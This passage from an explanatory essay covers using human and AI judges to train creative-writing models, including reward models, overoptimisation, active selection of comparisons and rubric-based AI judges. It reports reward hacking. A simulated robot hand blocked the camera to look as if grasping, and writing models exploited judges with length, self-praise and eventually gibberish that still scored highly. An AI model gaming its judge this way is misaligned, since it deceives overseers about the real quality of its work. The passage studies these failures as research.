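| 70% | 58% | 61% | 78% |
| 80% | 68% | 74% | 90% |
| 90% | 82% | 88% | 97% |

Suppose 70% of readers prefer the better text in each pair, and a majority vote of three readers sets the correct answer. An automatic judge that always picked the text most people prefer would still be marked wrong on more than one pair in five, and an ordinary reader would score 61%. A judge that scores 62% could therefore be about as good as one more reader or a good deal worse, depending on how much readers agree about the pairs in the test.

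Researchers can raise agreement by filtering out close calls, but some filters remove fewer of them than they seem to. For example, three people who must each choose a side will always produce a majority of at least two to one, even if they all toss coins. Ying and colleagues' rule is stricter, because annotators could give two texts the same score and the scores had to differ by a full point. Still, a pair can pass partly by luck when the scores are noisy and there are many texts to choose from.

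Disagreement among people cannot fully explain AI judges' low scores. If one judge scores 78% on a test, the labels must be at least that predictable, so a judge that scores 73% on the same pairs is missing something. The same reasoning applies to Ying and colleagues' test, where AI judges averaged 53.9% but one reward model scored 81.8% in English. The reward model may have exploited a giveaway such as length, but the other judges would still have missed that pattern.

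Scores below 50%, the level of guessing, are even more telling, because noisy labels pull every judge's score towards 50% and can't push it far below. On English scripts, 13 of Ying and colleagues' 14 AI judges scored under 50%, and three of them scored 17.4%. This looks like a consistent difference in taste between the AI judges and the annotators, although the percentages imply only about 23 pairs.

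Xia and colleagues have stronger evidence of this, from over a thousand items. One existing reward model picked the best of four stories only 14.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers found that existing reward models tend to prefer AI-written stories to human ones, and a human had written the "best" story in almost half the items. A model with that preference would be consistently wrong on many of those items.

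Upvotes measure popularity as well as quality. Reddit users can usually see how a story is doing before they vote, so they are more like the Music Lab participants who saw other people's choices than the ones who chose alone. Luck therefore probably decided some of the 22% of LitBench comparisons that the best models got wrong, and no reader could have predicted those results from the text.

Some of the 78% they got right may also reflect what Reddit users like. Fein and colleagues fitted a simple model to 32 features of the stories, and it predicted the winner 61.2% of the time. Witty dialogue and characters' inner thoughts counted in a story's favour. Of the features they list, sustained first-person narration had the most weight, and it counted against a story. That may be a real preference on this forum, but it is not a general rule of fiction.

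The researchers also tested their trained judge on new material. Two OpenAI models wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the judge picked the best and worst of each 64. Then 46 crowd workers compared the pairs, with 10 to 13 people reading each one. They preferred the story the judge had rated best 56.4% of the time. The researchers say this is better than guessing, but it isn't much for a choice between the best and worst of 64. Perhaps the stories were all much alike, or the crowd workers disagreed a lot. Preferences learned from human-written stories on Reddit also may not carry over well to AI-written ones.

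### Experts and ordinary readers

None of these studies gave the same pairs to experts and ordinary readers, which would be the obvious way to compare the two groups. Some indirect evidence suggests that one judge can't easily serve both.

Fein and colleagues tested their best Reddit-trained model on five other sets of comparisons, collected by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues. Much of the text was written by AI and then edited or labelled by experts. The model scored between 47% and 54% on four of the sets, about the same as guessing, and 66.8% on the fifth. Training on experts' edits also seems to transfer poorly. A reward model that Chakrabarty's group trained largely on such edits scored 24.0% in Xia and colleagues' four-way test, where guessing would score 25%.

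Experts and ordinary readers may want different things, but this comparison can't establish that, because the texts differed as well as the judges. A model trained to choose between two drafts of an AI-written paragraph could fail at choosing between two complete stories, or the reverse, even if everybody had the same taste.

A developer who wants to replace human judges has to decide whose judgements the model should predict. That choice affects how quickly the model can learn, because expert judgements are scarce. *Rewarding Creativity* used just over 4,000 training pairs from professional screenwriters and added labels from AI models that agreed with each other. Reddit users had produced more than ten times as many pairs by voting on what they read for pleasure.

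The difference between random error and an inability to detect quality matters even more when an automated judge trains a writing model. People's random disagreements cancel out when enough of them vote. If a machine's errors were random, they would cancel out too, so a judge that was right only 62% of the time could still be useful. Each verdict would carry about 0.04 bit of information, but a computer can produce millions of verdicts in the time a person takes to read one story.

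A judge's consistent errors don't cancel out, however many verdicts it gives. For example, the stories that Xia and colleagues' trained judge selected had more very short and very long sentences than the stories labelled best. The researchers suspect that the judge treats this unevenness, which is typical of human writing, as a sign of quality. A system trained against such a judge could easily overoptimise, raising its score just by varying sentence length. A judge that agrees with people 78% of the time might therefore be worse for training than one that agrees with them 62% of the time, depending on the kinds of mistakes each makes.

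## Reward models: predicting the human judgement

Reward models predict human judgements, which lets reinforcement learning run faster than people can judge. Biles's neural network for GenJam failed at this prediction, but a modern reward model has the advantage of starting as a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text.

### From comparisons to scores

The developer collects comparisons of the system's outputs, fits a reward model to them, and then uses its scores for reinforcement learning.

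The fitting needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If output A has the score *r_A* and output B has the score *r_B*, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two outputs have equal scores, people choose each one half the time. If one output leads by one point, people choose it 73% of the time, and if it leads by three points, they choose it 95% of the time. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. Chess ratings work in much the same way.

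Suppose ten readers compare stories A and B, and eight of them prefer A. The odds are 4 to 1, and the formula fits best if A's score is ln 4, or 1.39, above B's. Ten readers then compare B with story C, and six prefer B. The odds are now 1.5 to 1, which puts B 0.41 above C. If C's score is 0, B's is 0.41 and A's is 1.79. Nobody has compared A with C, but the formula predicts that 86% of readers would prefer A.

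A reward model calculates each score from the story's text, so unlike a table of scores for three stories, it can also score a fourth. Training adjusts the model's internal settings to minimise the sum of −log *P* over all the comparisons, where *P* is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made. If readers liked story A for its dialogue, the model may learn to give higher scores to good dialogue, including in stories that nobody has read.

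The formula puts every output on a single scale, which is a limitation for creative work. If half the readers love horror and the other half can't stand it, a horror story and a comedy may get equal scores, just as two dull stories would if nobody could tell them apart.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

The best-known early success was a backflip by Hopper, a simulated robot that is little more than a jointed leg. Christiano, Leike and colleagues described the work in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). A backflip is easy to recognise but hard to define in terms of joint angles and speeds.

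The robot began with random movements. Every so often, the program showed a researcher two clips, each a second or two long, and the researcher chose the one that looked more like a backflip. The reward model learned from these choices while the robot kept practising, using the model's latest version to score its movements. Because people make careless mistakes even when the answer is obvious, the researchers assumed that one answer in ten was random.

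After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to judge, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright. During the judging, it accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the work. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, but they considered the resulting backflip much less elegant. They were judging their own work, so this is only anecdotal evidence.

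The same method gave an even better ratio on Atari games. A full training run lasted 50 million steps, or about 930 hours of play, while 5,500 comparisons took people roughly five hours. Christiano and colleagues estimated that learning a separate reward model cuts human interaction by a factor of about a thousand. A run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, so they saw little point in reducing the number of human judgements much further.

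On simulated robot tasks that already had a known score, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the score itself. But in the Atari game Qbert, the system trained on human feedback never beat the first level. The researchers suspected that short clips of the game were confusing to judge.

That problem is much worse for fiction. A backflip fits into two seconds, but a reader needs much longer to judge a plot. At sixteen minutes per pair of 2,000-word stories, 900 comparisons would take 240 hours instead of one hour.

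Language also needed more comparisons. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), about 5,000 human labels were enough to teach an early language model to continue text in a chosen style, but summarising took 60,000. The people labelling the summaries preferred sentences copied straight from the original, so the model learned to copy. The problem was their choices, which the reward model had predicted well enough. Similarly, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the picture so that people could judge depth.

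### Overoptimisation

A reward model can also make mistakes when the human judgements it learned from are correct, because it is reliable only for the kind of output people judged. Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, from a program that knew the true score instead of from a person. A system trained this way to play Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to very long rallies.

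*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this kind of failure for language models. Using people would have taken a huge number of judgements, so the researchers replaced them with a large reward model, which they called the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller "proxy" models learned from most of those labels. The researchers then used a proxy to improve a language model's answers and checked the results with the gold model, so "true quality" in this experiment means the gold model's score.

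The researchers raised the proxy's score in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the system writes *n* answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the system itself. To compare mild and heavy use of the proxy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the answers had moved from the original system's. The KL divergence is the average of ln(new probability ÷ old probability) over the answers the new system gives. If every answer it gives had become ten times as probable as before, the KL divergence would be ln 10, or about 2.3.

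With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true quality followed two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Roughly, α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. Quality rises to a peak at *d* = α/2β for best-of-*n*, or *d* = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning, and then falls. All the improvement is gone at twice the peak distance for best-of-*n* and at 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. The proxy's own score keeps rising for much longer, so a developer who watches only that score won't see the decline.

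With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-*n*, quality peaks at *d* = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of 24 million would be no better than taking the first answer. The formula has some predictive power, since Gao and colleagues proposed it based on tests with up to 1,000 answers and then found that it also fitted tests with up to 60,000.

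The researchers varied the size of the proxy from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they tolerated more optimisation. More comparisons also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000. Making the language model itself larger hardly moved the peak. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point didn't help either, since this worked much like stopping training early.

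Random error alone wouldn't produce such a peak. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality plus independent random noise, and both follow a bell curve. If quality has variance *V* and the noise has variance *W*, then *V*/(*V* + *W*) of any increase in the score reflects a real increase in quality. With equal variances, half of the increase is real, and raising the score further still raises quality.

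Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to patterns that hold among the judged answers but not among answers very different from them. For example, longer answers may be better within the usual range of lengths. A proxy that learns this pattern will also reward answers far longer than any that people judged, even if the extra length makes them worse.

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the system directly on people's comparisons, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with the language model GPT-4 judging quality.

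### A test on creative writing

Those measurements used general prompts and model judges. The closest evidence on creative writing comes from *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Chinese company Tencent. Its reward model was trained on 200,000 pairs of texts in which people had picked the better one. At five minutes per pair, one person working full time would need about eight years to judge them all.

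When the researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter language model using only this reward model, the training score rose higher than under any other method they tried. The model's texts grew to more than 1,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average, and it became worse at following instructions. Its score fell from 83.4% to 80.4% on a test of checkable requirements, such as word counts, and from 74.8% to 68.4% on a test of more complex instructions.

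Liao and colleagues conclude that the model was exploiting the reward model rather than writing better. This seems too harsh, because the average mark from their own AI judge rose from 6.14 to 7.05. The model probably improved by that judge's standards while also exploiting a preference for long texts. The result is evidence of overoptimisation in following instructions, but it doesn't show literary quality rising and then falling.

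They added a second AI model that lists the requirements in a prompt and checks whether a text meets all of them. A text that fails loses enough points to put it below its group's average. In their example, three texts total 19 points, and the one that breaks a rule has 8. Deducting 4 points leaves that text with 4 and lowers the group average to 5. The training method rewards only texts that score above their group's average, so it now treats the text that breaks the rule as an example to avoid.

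People compared the results on 200 prompts. They preferred the combined method to the writing reward alone in 45.5% of cases, and to a simple average of the two scores in 33.5%. Some of the remaining cases were ties, so the combined method could still have won more often than it lost in both comparisons, but both figures are far below the 72.75% win rate in the paper's abstract.

These human comparisons were between training methods, so they don't show how much training with the reward model improved the original model. An AI judge compared texts from the original and trained models with reference answers that human experts had chosen as the best from six strong AI systems. The original model won 3.9% of the time and the trained one 11.6%. If the judge's verdicts are accurate, the 200,000 human comparisons helped a good deal, but the trained model was still far behind the best systems of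 2025.

### Going back to the judges

Collecting more comparisons of the original system's work might seem the obvious way to get further. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that this has sharply diminishing returns. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that training allows, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

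$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The reason is similar to why the tallest of a thousand people isn't much taller than the tallest of a hundred. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, formulas of this type accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The experiments again used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, and the prompts were general rather than creative.

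If we take the formula literally and ignore its constants, going from 20,000 to 200,000 comparisons raises the achievable improvement by only 11%. Doubling the improvement achievable with 20,000 would take more than 10¹⁷ comparisons. But the theory assumes that the developer picks all the pairs without knowing anything about which outputs are good. Asking people to compare the improved system's outputs breaks that assumption.

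Gao and colleagues worked out what their own formula implies for this approach. Suppose a developer divides the training into *k* rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons in each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total improvement is

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

For a fixed distance, the benefit of extra rounds grows slowly. Twenty rounds provide about 42% of the extra improvement that 1,300 rounds would, which is encouraging for anyone hoping that a few dozen rounds are enough.

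However, fresh judgements also let the system move further before quality falls. Under the formula, with *k* rounds the peak is *k* times as far away and the total improvement is *k* times as large. Each round adds the same amount, and the system can't improve faster than people complete the rounds. This is a weaker version of the original argument, because people have to judge only a sample of the work in each round instead of every attempt.

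The sum can't stay accurate indefinitely. Gao and colleagues expect their formula to fail for very small steps, and later rounds would presumably bring less improvement as the writing got better. Nobody has measured how α and β change as a system goes from writing decent stories to excellent ones.

In practice, a round also takes longer than the reading alone, because the developer has to organise the judges and retrain the models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes updating models with fresh human feedback roughly once a week. At that pace, 20 rounds would take about five months and 1,300 would take 25 years.

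### Choosing which pairs to show

A developer can also try to learn more from each comparison. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of the human answers, then showed people the clips on which those models disagreed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing clips at random.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had much more success with a similar idea. A language model with nine billion parameters writes 16 answers to each prompt. A reward model with 100 small networks attached then makes 100 slightly different predictions about which answer in each pair a person would prefer. The system requests feedback on the pair for which these predictions vary most.

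The 100 networks' predictions differ mainly where the networks have little evidence, which isn't necessarily where readers disagree. If many earlier answers show that readers are evenly split on some matter, all the networks can predict 50%. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is a request to classify a comment's sentiment as positive or negative. Comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." would teach the system almost nothing, so the program selects "positive" and "Neutral" for comparison instead.

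The program updates both the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons, so people keep judging the system's current work. Earlier methods of this kind tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive amount to every reward signal.

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their method matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000 comparisons of the original model's answers. All of these comparisons were simulated by a reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had itself learned from human feedback and also judged the final results. It chose between answers using the Bradley–Terry formula, the same formula that the system's own reward model assumes. Real people get tired and don't all share one scale of quality, so the reduction in comparisons could well be smaller with them. The prompts covered writing,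 coding, mathematics and other subjects, but the paper gives no separate result for creative work.

The paper's most striking estimate, that one million comparisons could match the results of a billion under ordinary RLHF, is an extrapolation. The experiments stopped at 200,000 comparisons, so the researchers had to extend the curve for ordinary RLHF to 5,000 times as much data as they had. A small error in the curve's shape could change the estimate enormously.

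Theoretical work supports the idea that the choice of pairs matters. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show that some earlier methods can keep collecting unhelpful comparisons for a very long time. For example, if a system has little data on how two new styles compare with its old one, but keeps asking people to compare the new styles with each other, it never finds out whether either is an improvement. Li and Yan suggest comparing an answer from the current system with one from the previous version. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead keep track of which kinds of pairs people have already compared and steer the system towards the kinds they have rarely seen.

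Choosing more informative comparisons reduces the number of labels needed, but it can add rounds of labelling. At 64 comparisons per update, 20,000 comparisons take 313 rounds, while ordinary RLHF can collect all 200,000 at once. The table shows the minimum reading time for pairs of 2,000-word stories, at 16 minutes a pair, if the tenfold saving held for them.

| Judges available | 200,000 comparisons, all at once | 20,000 comparisons, 64 at a time |
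|---|---|---|
| 64 | 833 hours | 83 hours |
| 640 | 83 hours | 83 hours |
| 6,400 | 9 hours | 83 hours |

The total cost of reading at $20 an hour would fall from about $1.07 million to $107,000, which would matter a great deal to a university lab. A company that could hire thousands of readers would also pay less, but it would wait longer for the result. For novels, at twelve hours a pair, the 313 rounds would take nearly two years of forty-hour weeks. Having readers compare 1,000 pairs at a time would reduce this to 20 rounds over six weeks, but Asghari and colleagues note that RLHF improves more with more frequent updates.

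## AI judges and written criteria in place of people

Developers who use a reward model still have to collect more human feedback whenever the system's work changes much. An AI judge could make this unnecessary, because it can write an assessment of each new attempt throughout training.

*Writer-R1* (2026), a paper on training models to write, includes the instruction given to its judge. The judge must act as a rigorous academic reviewer and go through a rubric item by item. For each item, it writes the item's name, a score out of the maximum, and comments on strengths and possible improvements. A program can then convert the scores into a reward. The score comes before the comments, so unless the model reasons beforehand, the comments can't make that score more accurate. Other judges read two texts and discuss them before choosing one.

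Motwani and colleagues used an AI judge to compare eight stories in every possible pair, on up to 13 criteria. Even with one prompt per round, that comes to about 255,000 verdicts over 1,300 rounds. The stories could be roughly 750 words long, so a person who reread both stories for every verdict would need about 25,000 hours, or nearly 13 years of full-time work. Someone who read each story once and remembered all eight would still need 520 hours. With the AI judge, the training runs took one to three days.

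People still supply much of the judgement, but in advance. A language model first learns what makes a good story from human writing, which presumably includes many book reviews. People also write the rubric, or decide how a model should write one, and choose the judge. Researchers often train the judge on people's preferences as well, which makes it a reward model that gives reasons. In papers, "learning without human feedback" therefore usually means that no person judged the system's own attempts during training.

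### Judging is easier than writing

A model can learn from its own judgments only if it is better at recognising a good story than at writing one. Many readers are, and language models seem to be too. Motwani and colleagues had a model write several stories for each prompt, compare them in pairs and keep the winner. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, then compared these winners with ordinary stories by the model that wrote them. The winners did better even when the model had chosen from only two stories. Their advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for an eight-billion-parameter model than for a four-billion-parameter one.

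For a choice between two stories, the expected gain in quality from letting the judge choose is

$$\text{gain} = \mu \times \nu$$

Here *μ* is the average difference in quality between two stories, and *ν* is how far the judge's chance of picking the better one exceeds 50%, with pairs that differ more in quality counting for more. If two stories differ by 10 points out of 100 on average and the judge picks the better one 65% of the time, the gain is 10 × 0.15, or 1.5 points. The researchers also prove that, for very small training steps, the writer's improvement is proportional to this gain.

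Learning stops if the judge can no longer tell the writer's stories apart, or if the stories all become equally good, which makes *μ* zero. If the writer finds tricks that fool the judge, *ν* can become negative, and training then makes the writing worse.

The formula treats quality as a measurable number. In the experiment, GPT-5.2 supplied that number, so the result shows that a small model's choices tend to agree with a large model's, though both could favor the same bad work.

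### Judges that learn from people's choices

In *Writing-Zero* (2025), Jia, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen language models, trained an AI judge on people's preferences. They then used it to train models to write, mainly in Chinese.

The researchers started with 30,000 pairs of texts and kept about 10,000 in which an ordinary reward model rated one text clearly better. For 1,000 of these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote principles suited to the request, a critique of both texts and a score for each. Claude gave the higher score to whichever text came first about 60% of the time, so the researchers showed it every pair in both orders. They kept the 500 pairs for which it agreed with the known preference both times.

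A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters learned to imitate these critiques. It then practised on more pairs and earned a reward when it gave the preferred text the higher score. This reward was verifiable because people had already chosen the better text in each pair.

To train a writer, the program has it produce a group of texts for one request and picks one at random as a reference. The judge compares each text with the reference and gives it +1 if it is better and −1 otherwise. Because the reference comes from the writer's latest work, the standard rises as the writer improves. The program skips a request if almost all or almost none of the texts beat the reference, because the verdicts then hardly distinguish between the texts. In a group of 16, for example, the program keeps a request with 12 wins, where the scores add up to 8, but skips one with 13 wins, where they add up to 10.

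*Rewarding Creativity*, also from Alibaba, uses the same +1 and −1 to train a model that continues stories. The model receives character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of what should happen next. The judge reads two versions of the next part, discusses qualities such as coherence, originality and emotional engagement, and then picks one.

The screenwriters who labelled this judge's training pairs hadn't recorded reasons for their choices, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write them. They kept Gemini's reasons only where it made the same choice as the screenwriters regardless of the order in which the pair was shown, which left about 1,400 of more than 4,000 pairs. The judge was first trained to imitate Gemini's reasoning on those pairs. It then practised on the rest, and on pairs where several AI models had all made the same choice. Confident mistakes and hesitant correct answers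 counted three times as much as confident correct ones, so training focused less on what the judge had already learned.

This judge agreed with screenwriters much more often than an ordinary reward model of the same size, which agreed with them only 54.1% of the time. The researchers credit the judge's explicit reasoning. But the judge had also learned from Gemini's explanations, which an ordinary reward model can't use, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from those explanations and how much from reasoning before the verdict. The writing model receives only the verdict, as +1 or −1, so the reasoning can help it only by making the verdict more accurate.

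*UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Baidu and two universities, used an AI judge that wrote new criteria for every request. For a scary story these might include a plot twist and atmosphere, and for a greeting card, warmth and brevity. The judge learned from the Reddit votes collected by Fein and colleagues and from about 6,000 judgements of short Chinese greetings. A text gains 2 points if it beats another from the same group and loses 2 if it doesn't.

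The researchers also built some of their own opinions into the reward. They believe that long pieces need an outline and that outlines spoil short ones, so a text that breaks either rule loses 5 points. Leaving aside a separate penalty for length, a long story that wins its comparison without an outline scores −3, while one that loses with an outline scores −2, so good writing can't make up for a missing outline. The reward trained the larger models quite directly to tell when to plan, though Wei and colleagues describe this ability as "emergent".

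### Criteria that change during training

Motwani and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original model as the judge. They also had the model write its own 200 training prompts by reading short stories and working out what requests might have produced them. People's main contribution was a list of 13 criteria.

The judge applies each criterion separately, and a story's score is the share of the other seven stories it beats on that criterion. For the first 100 rounds, the only criterion is whether the story does what the prompt asked. The program then adds another criterion every 100 rounds, starting with plot and character and ending with originality. The newest criterion carries half the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally.

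In round 250, for example, character counts for 50%, and plot and following the prompt count for 25% each. Suppose a story beats six of the other seven on character, three on plot and four on following the prompt. Its reward is

$$0.5 \times \tfrac{6}{7} + 0.25 \times \tfrac{3}{7} + 0.25 \times \tfrac{4}{7} \approx 0.68$$

The average reward is always 0.5, so training makes this kind of story more likely.

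There are two reasons for adding the criteria gradually. First, an overall verdict doesn't show which quality decided it. If 13 criteria count equally and the stories are close, one overall verdict carries about 1/169 as much information about originality as a verdict on originality alone. Second, training too long on one criterion makes the stories worse. When the researchers trained models on a single criterion for 200 rounds, scores on it kept rising, but the stories' overall quality peaked at about round 100 and then fell.

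They tested the parts of the method separately, with GPT-5.2 comparing the results with the original model's stories.

| What the judge did | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Scored each story, all criteria at once | 57.5% |
| Scored each story, criteria added gradually | 55.7% |
| Compared pairs, all criteria at once | 69.6% |
| Compared pairs, criteria added gradually | 73.9% |

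Comparing pairs made most of the difference, because a comparison produces a winner even when every story would score nine out of ten. The changing criteria added only four points, which could easily be noise in a test of 40 pairs of stories. On a second benchmark, the model trained on all the criteria at once did slightly better, but on a third, the model trained by adding them gradually did clearly better.

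The order of the criteria doesn't seem to matter much. The researchers had arranged them like a writing course, with the basics first, but three random orders won between 73.9% and 81.0% of comparisons.

Written criteria may also leave out qualities that matter to readers. *EvoRubric* (2026) uses a model to vet proposed criteria and instructs it to reject "beautiful prose" and "captivating style" as too subjective. This is sensible if the judge has to apply each criterion consistently, but beautiful prose is one of the main reasons people read some novels.

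Teachers use rubrics for fiction. *Art or Artifice?* (2023) describes one that creative writing professors helped to check, with nine elements that include voice, setting and dialogue. But the expert panels in Amabile's technique agree without any list of criteria, so their agreement may rest partly on qualities that no rubric lists. A developer could instead ask an AI judge which story is better, but the AI learning to write would then get only overall verdicts, which are less informative.

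### How writers fool their judges

A judge's accuracy can be a poor guide to how well it trains a writing model. The judge that Jia and colleagues trained agreed with people on 57.5% of creative and cultural texts and 54.8% of everyday ones, such as messages to friends. An ordinary reward model, trained on much more data, agreed with people on 64.7% and 62.8%. Yet when each was used to train a writing model from the same starting model, the one trained with the less accurate judge did better, averaging 3.84 on the researchers' own test against 2.83. The scores came from a separate model trained on people's preferences for that test.

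The writer trained with the ordinary reward model had learned to exploit that model's weaknesses. Its texts were 45% longer, and more than a fifth of their length explained how well they met the request, compared with less than 5% for the other writer. The training methods also differed, so the judge may not be the only cause, but the result fits the idea that consistent errors do more damage than random ones.

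Some of the first writer's output eventually became unreadable gibberish. The same writer scored 8.87 out of 10 on WritingBench, a public test graded by an AI judge. This was the highest score among the models the researchers listed, above the 8.55 of DeepSeek-R1, a leading model at the time.

Wei and colleagues also used WritingBench for their main long-form results. Their largest model's score rose from 77.1 to 82.4 out of 100 after training. The improvement may be real, but WritingBench is weak evidence for it because the test gave its highest mark to a writer of gibberish.

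A model that judges its own work can miss faults that any human reader would notice. Motwani and colleagues found a string of stray symbols in the first sentence of one story by a model trained against a fixed rubric, where the sentence should have said how long the heroine had been a reporter. The model also repeated phrases more than it had before training.

Pairwise judging doesn't penalize a fault that all the stories share. If all eight end with the hero gazing at the horizon, none of them loses a comparison because of it. Training tends to make shared faults more likely by reducing variety, which researchers track by measuring entropy, the unpredictability of a model's word choices. With the fixed rubric, entropy fell to 73% of its original level. It fell to 83% within 300 rounds when pairs were compared on all the criteria at once, but was still at 93% at the end when criteria were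 added gradually. Preserving variety is a better argument for changing the criteria than the four extra points.

A developer can use other AI models as additional judges, but their judgments vary. On one benchmark, GPT-5.2 chose the trained model's stories over the original model's 69.3% of the time, DeepSeek V3.2 65.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 59.2%. When Claude scored the stories one at a time instead, it gave the trained model slightly lower marks than the original.

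People can check the work without judging all of it. If readers compare 100 pairs of stories, each with one from the current model and one from an earlier model, the result has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which is enough to notice gibberish or a serious decline but not a slight one. Comparing 100 pairs of 750-word stories takes ten hours of reading. A check after every 100 rounds would take 130 hours in total, while people would need 25,000 hours to give every verdict.

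Saving waiting time matters more for long works. With enough readers, comparing novels at 13 checks would delay training by 156 hours, whereas comparing them in all 1,300 rounds would delay it by years. But checks only detect that something has gone wrong. If readers kept finding that the novels had not improved, the developer would need a better judge, which might require many more human judgements.

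### What human readers thought

The best test of an AI judge is whether people who had no part in the training, and don't know which model wrote what, prefer the trained model's work. In such a test by Motwani and colleagues, three native English speakers with professional creative writing experience each compared 500 pairs of stories, blind and in random order. The 70.5% preference for the trained model comes from this test. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, and they showed no significant preference for longer stories. The trained model did better than the original on every quality they rated, with its smallest lead on coherence, at 61.5%.

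The two Alibaba studies also used human evaluators, but their main texts don't say who these people were or whether they knew which model wrote each text. The table gives the results for the trained models.

| Study | Compared with | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rewarding Creativity* | Same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| *Rewarding Creativity* | Model trained with an ordinary reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
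| *Rewarding Creativity* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | Same model before reinforcement learning | 28.3% | 63.9% | 7.8% |
| Jia and colleagues | Model trained with an ordinary reward model | 16.9% | 72.3% | 10.8% |

Jia and colleagues used only 166 requests, and most comparisons ended in a tie. The improvement over the original model is still convincing, with 47 wins to 13 losses. The lead over the model trained with an ordinary reward model, 28 wins to 18 losses, is not convincing, because two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. Both results are for a model that had learned from examples before reinforcement learning. The paper reports no human comparison for the model that started from scratch, whose counterpart ended up producing gibberish.

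The win over Gemini 2.5 Pro is the most impressive result, since Gemini was among the best commercial models of 2025. But the win wasn't due to the judge alone, because the winning model had also trained on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text and learned to imitate some 5,000 excerpts from published novels. The comparison with the same model before reinforcement learning is a better measure of what the judge added.

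Wei and colleagues report only AI-judged results for their writing models in the main text. Motwani and colleagues therefore provide the clearest evidence of improvement as judged by people, though people compared their trained model only with the original model. The evidence that their method beats a fixed rubric comes entirely from AI judges.

The trained model was also still a fairly weak writer. GPT-5.2 preferred its stories to those of a model with 14 billion parameters that had not been trained this way only 27.9% of the time, up from 1.8% before training. The method looked more promising when applied to the larger model itself. GPT-5.2 preferred that model's stories after training to its earlier ones 75.2% of the time, compared with 54.6% for the smallest model tested. But 14 billion parameters is still small for a language model, and no human readers compared the larger model's stories.

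## Learning from published works and audience behaviour

Developers can also get human judgements without hiring raters. Writers, editors and readers have already decided which books are worth keeping, and the users of a website show what they like when they click, rate or buy something. However, the judgements made about existing books don't cover what a new system writes, and clicks often measure something other than quality.

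### Training on an author's books

A published novel reflects many judgments. The writer threw away bad sentences, an editor cut weak chapters, and enough readers bought the author's earlier books to justify another. A developer can use these judgments through fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller collection of text. The model learns to predict the words in the books, and nobody has to score the model's own writing.

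*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested how good the results can be. Twenty-eight writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. For each passage, the writer received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style, and a detailed account of what should happen, based on a real passage by that author. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, with no extra training.

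The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one. Each fine-tuned copy learned to write the passages from these descriptions. The researchers excluded the passages used for the test from the training data.

Readers compared AI passages with human ones without knowing which was which. The expert readers were the MFA writers, who never judged their own work, and the general readers were 516 college-educated people recruited online. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage.

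| Readers | Question | AI with instructions only | AI fine-tuned on the author |
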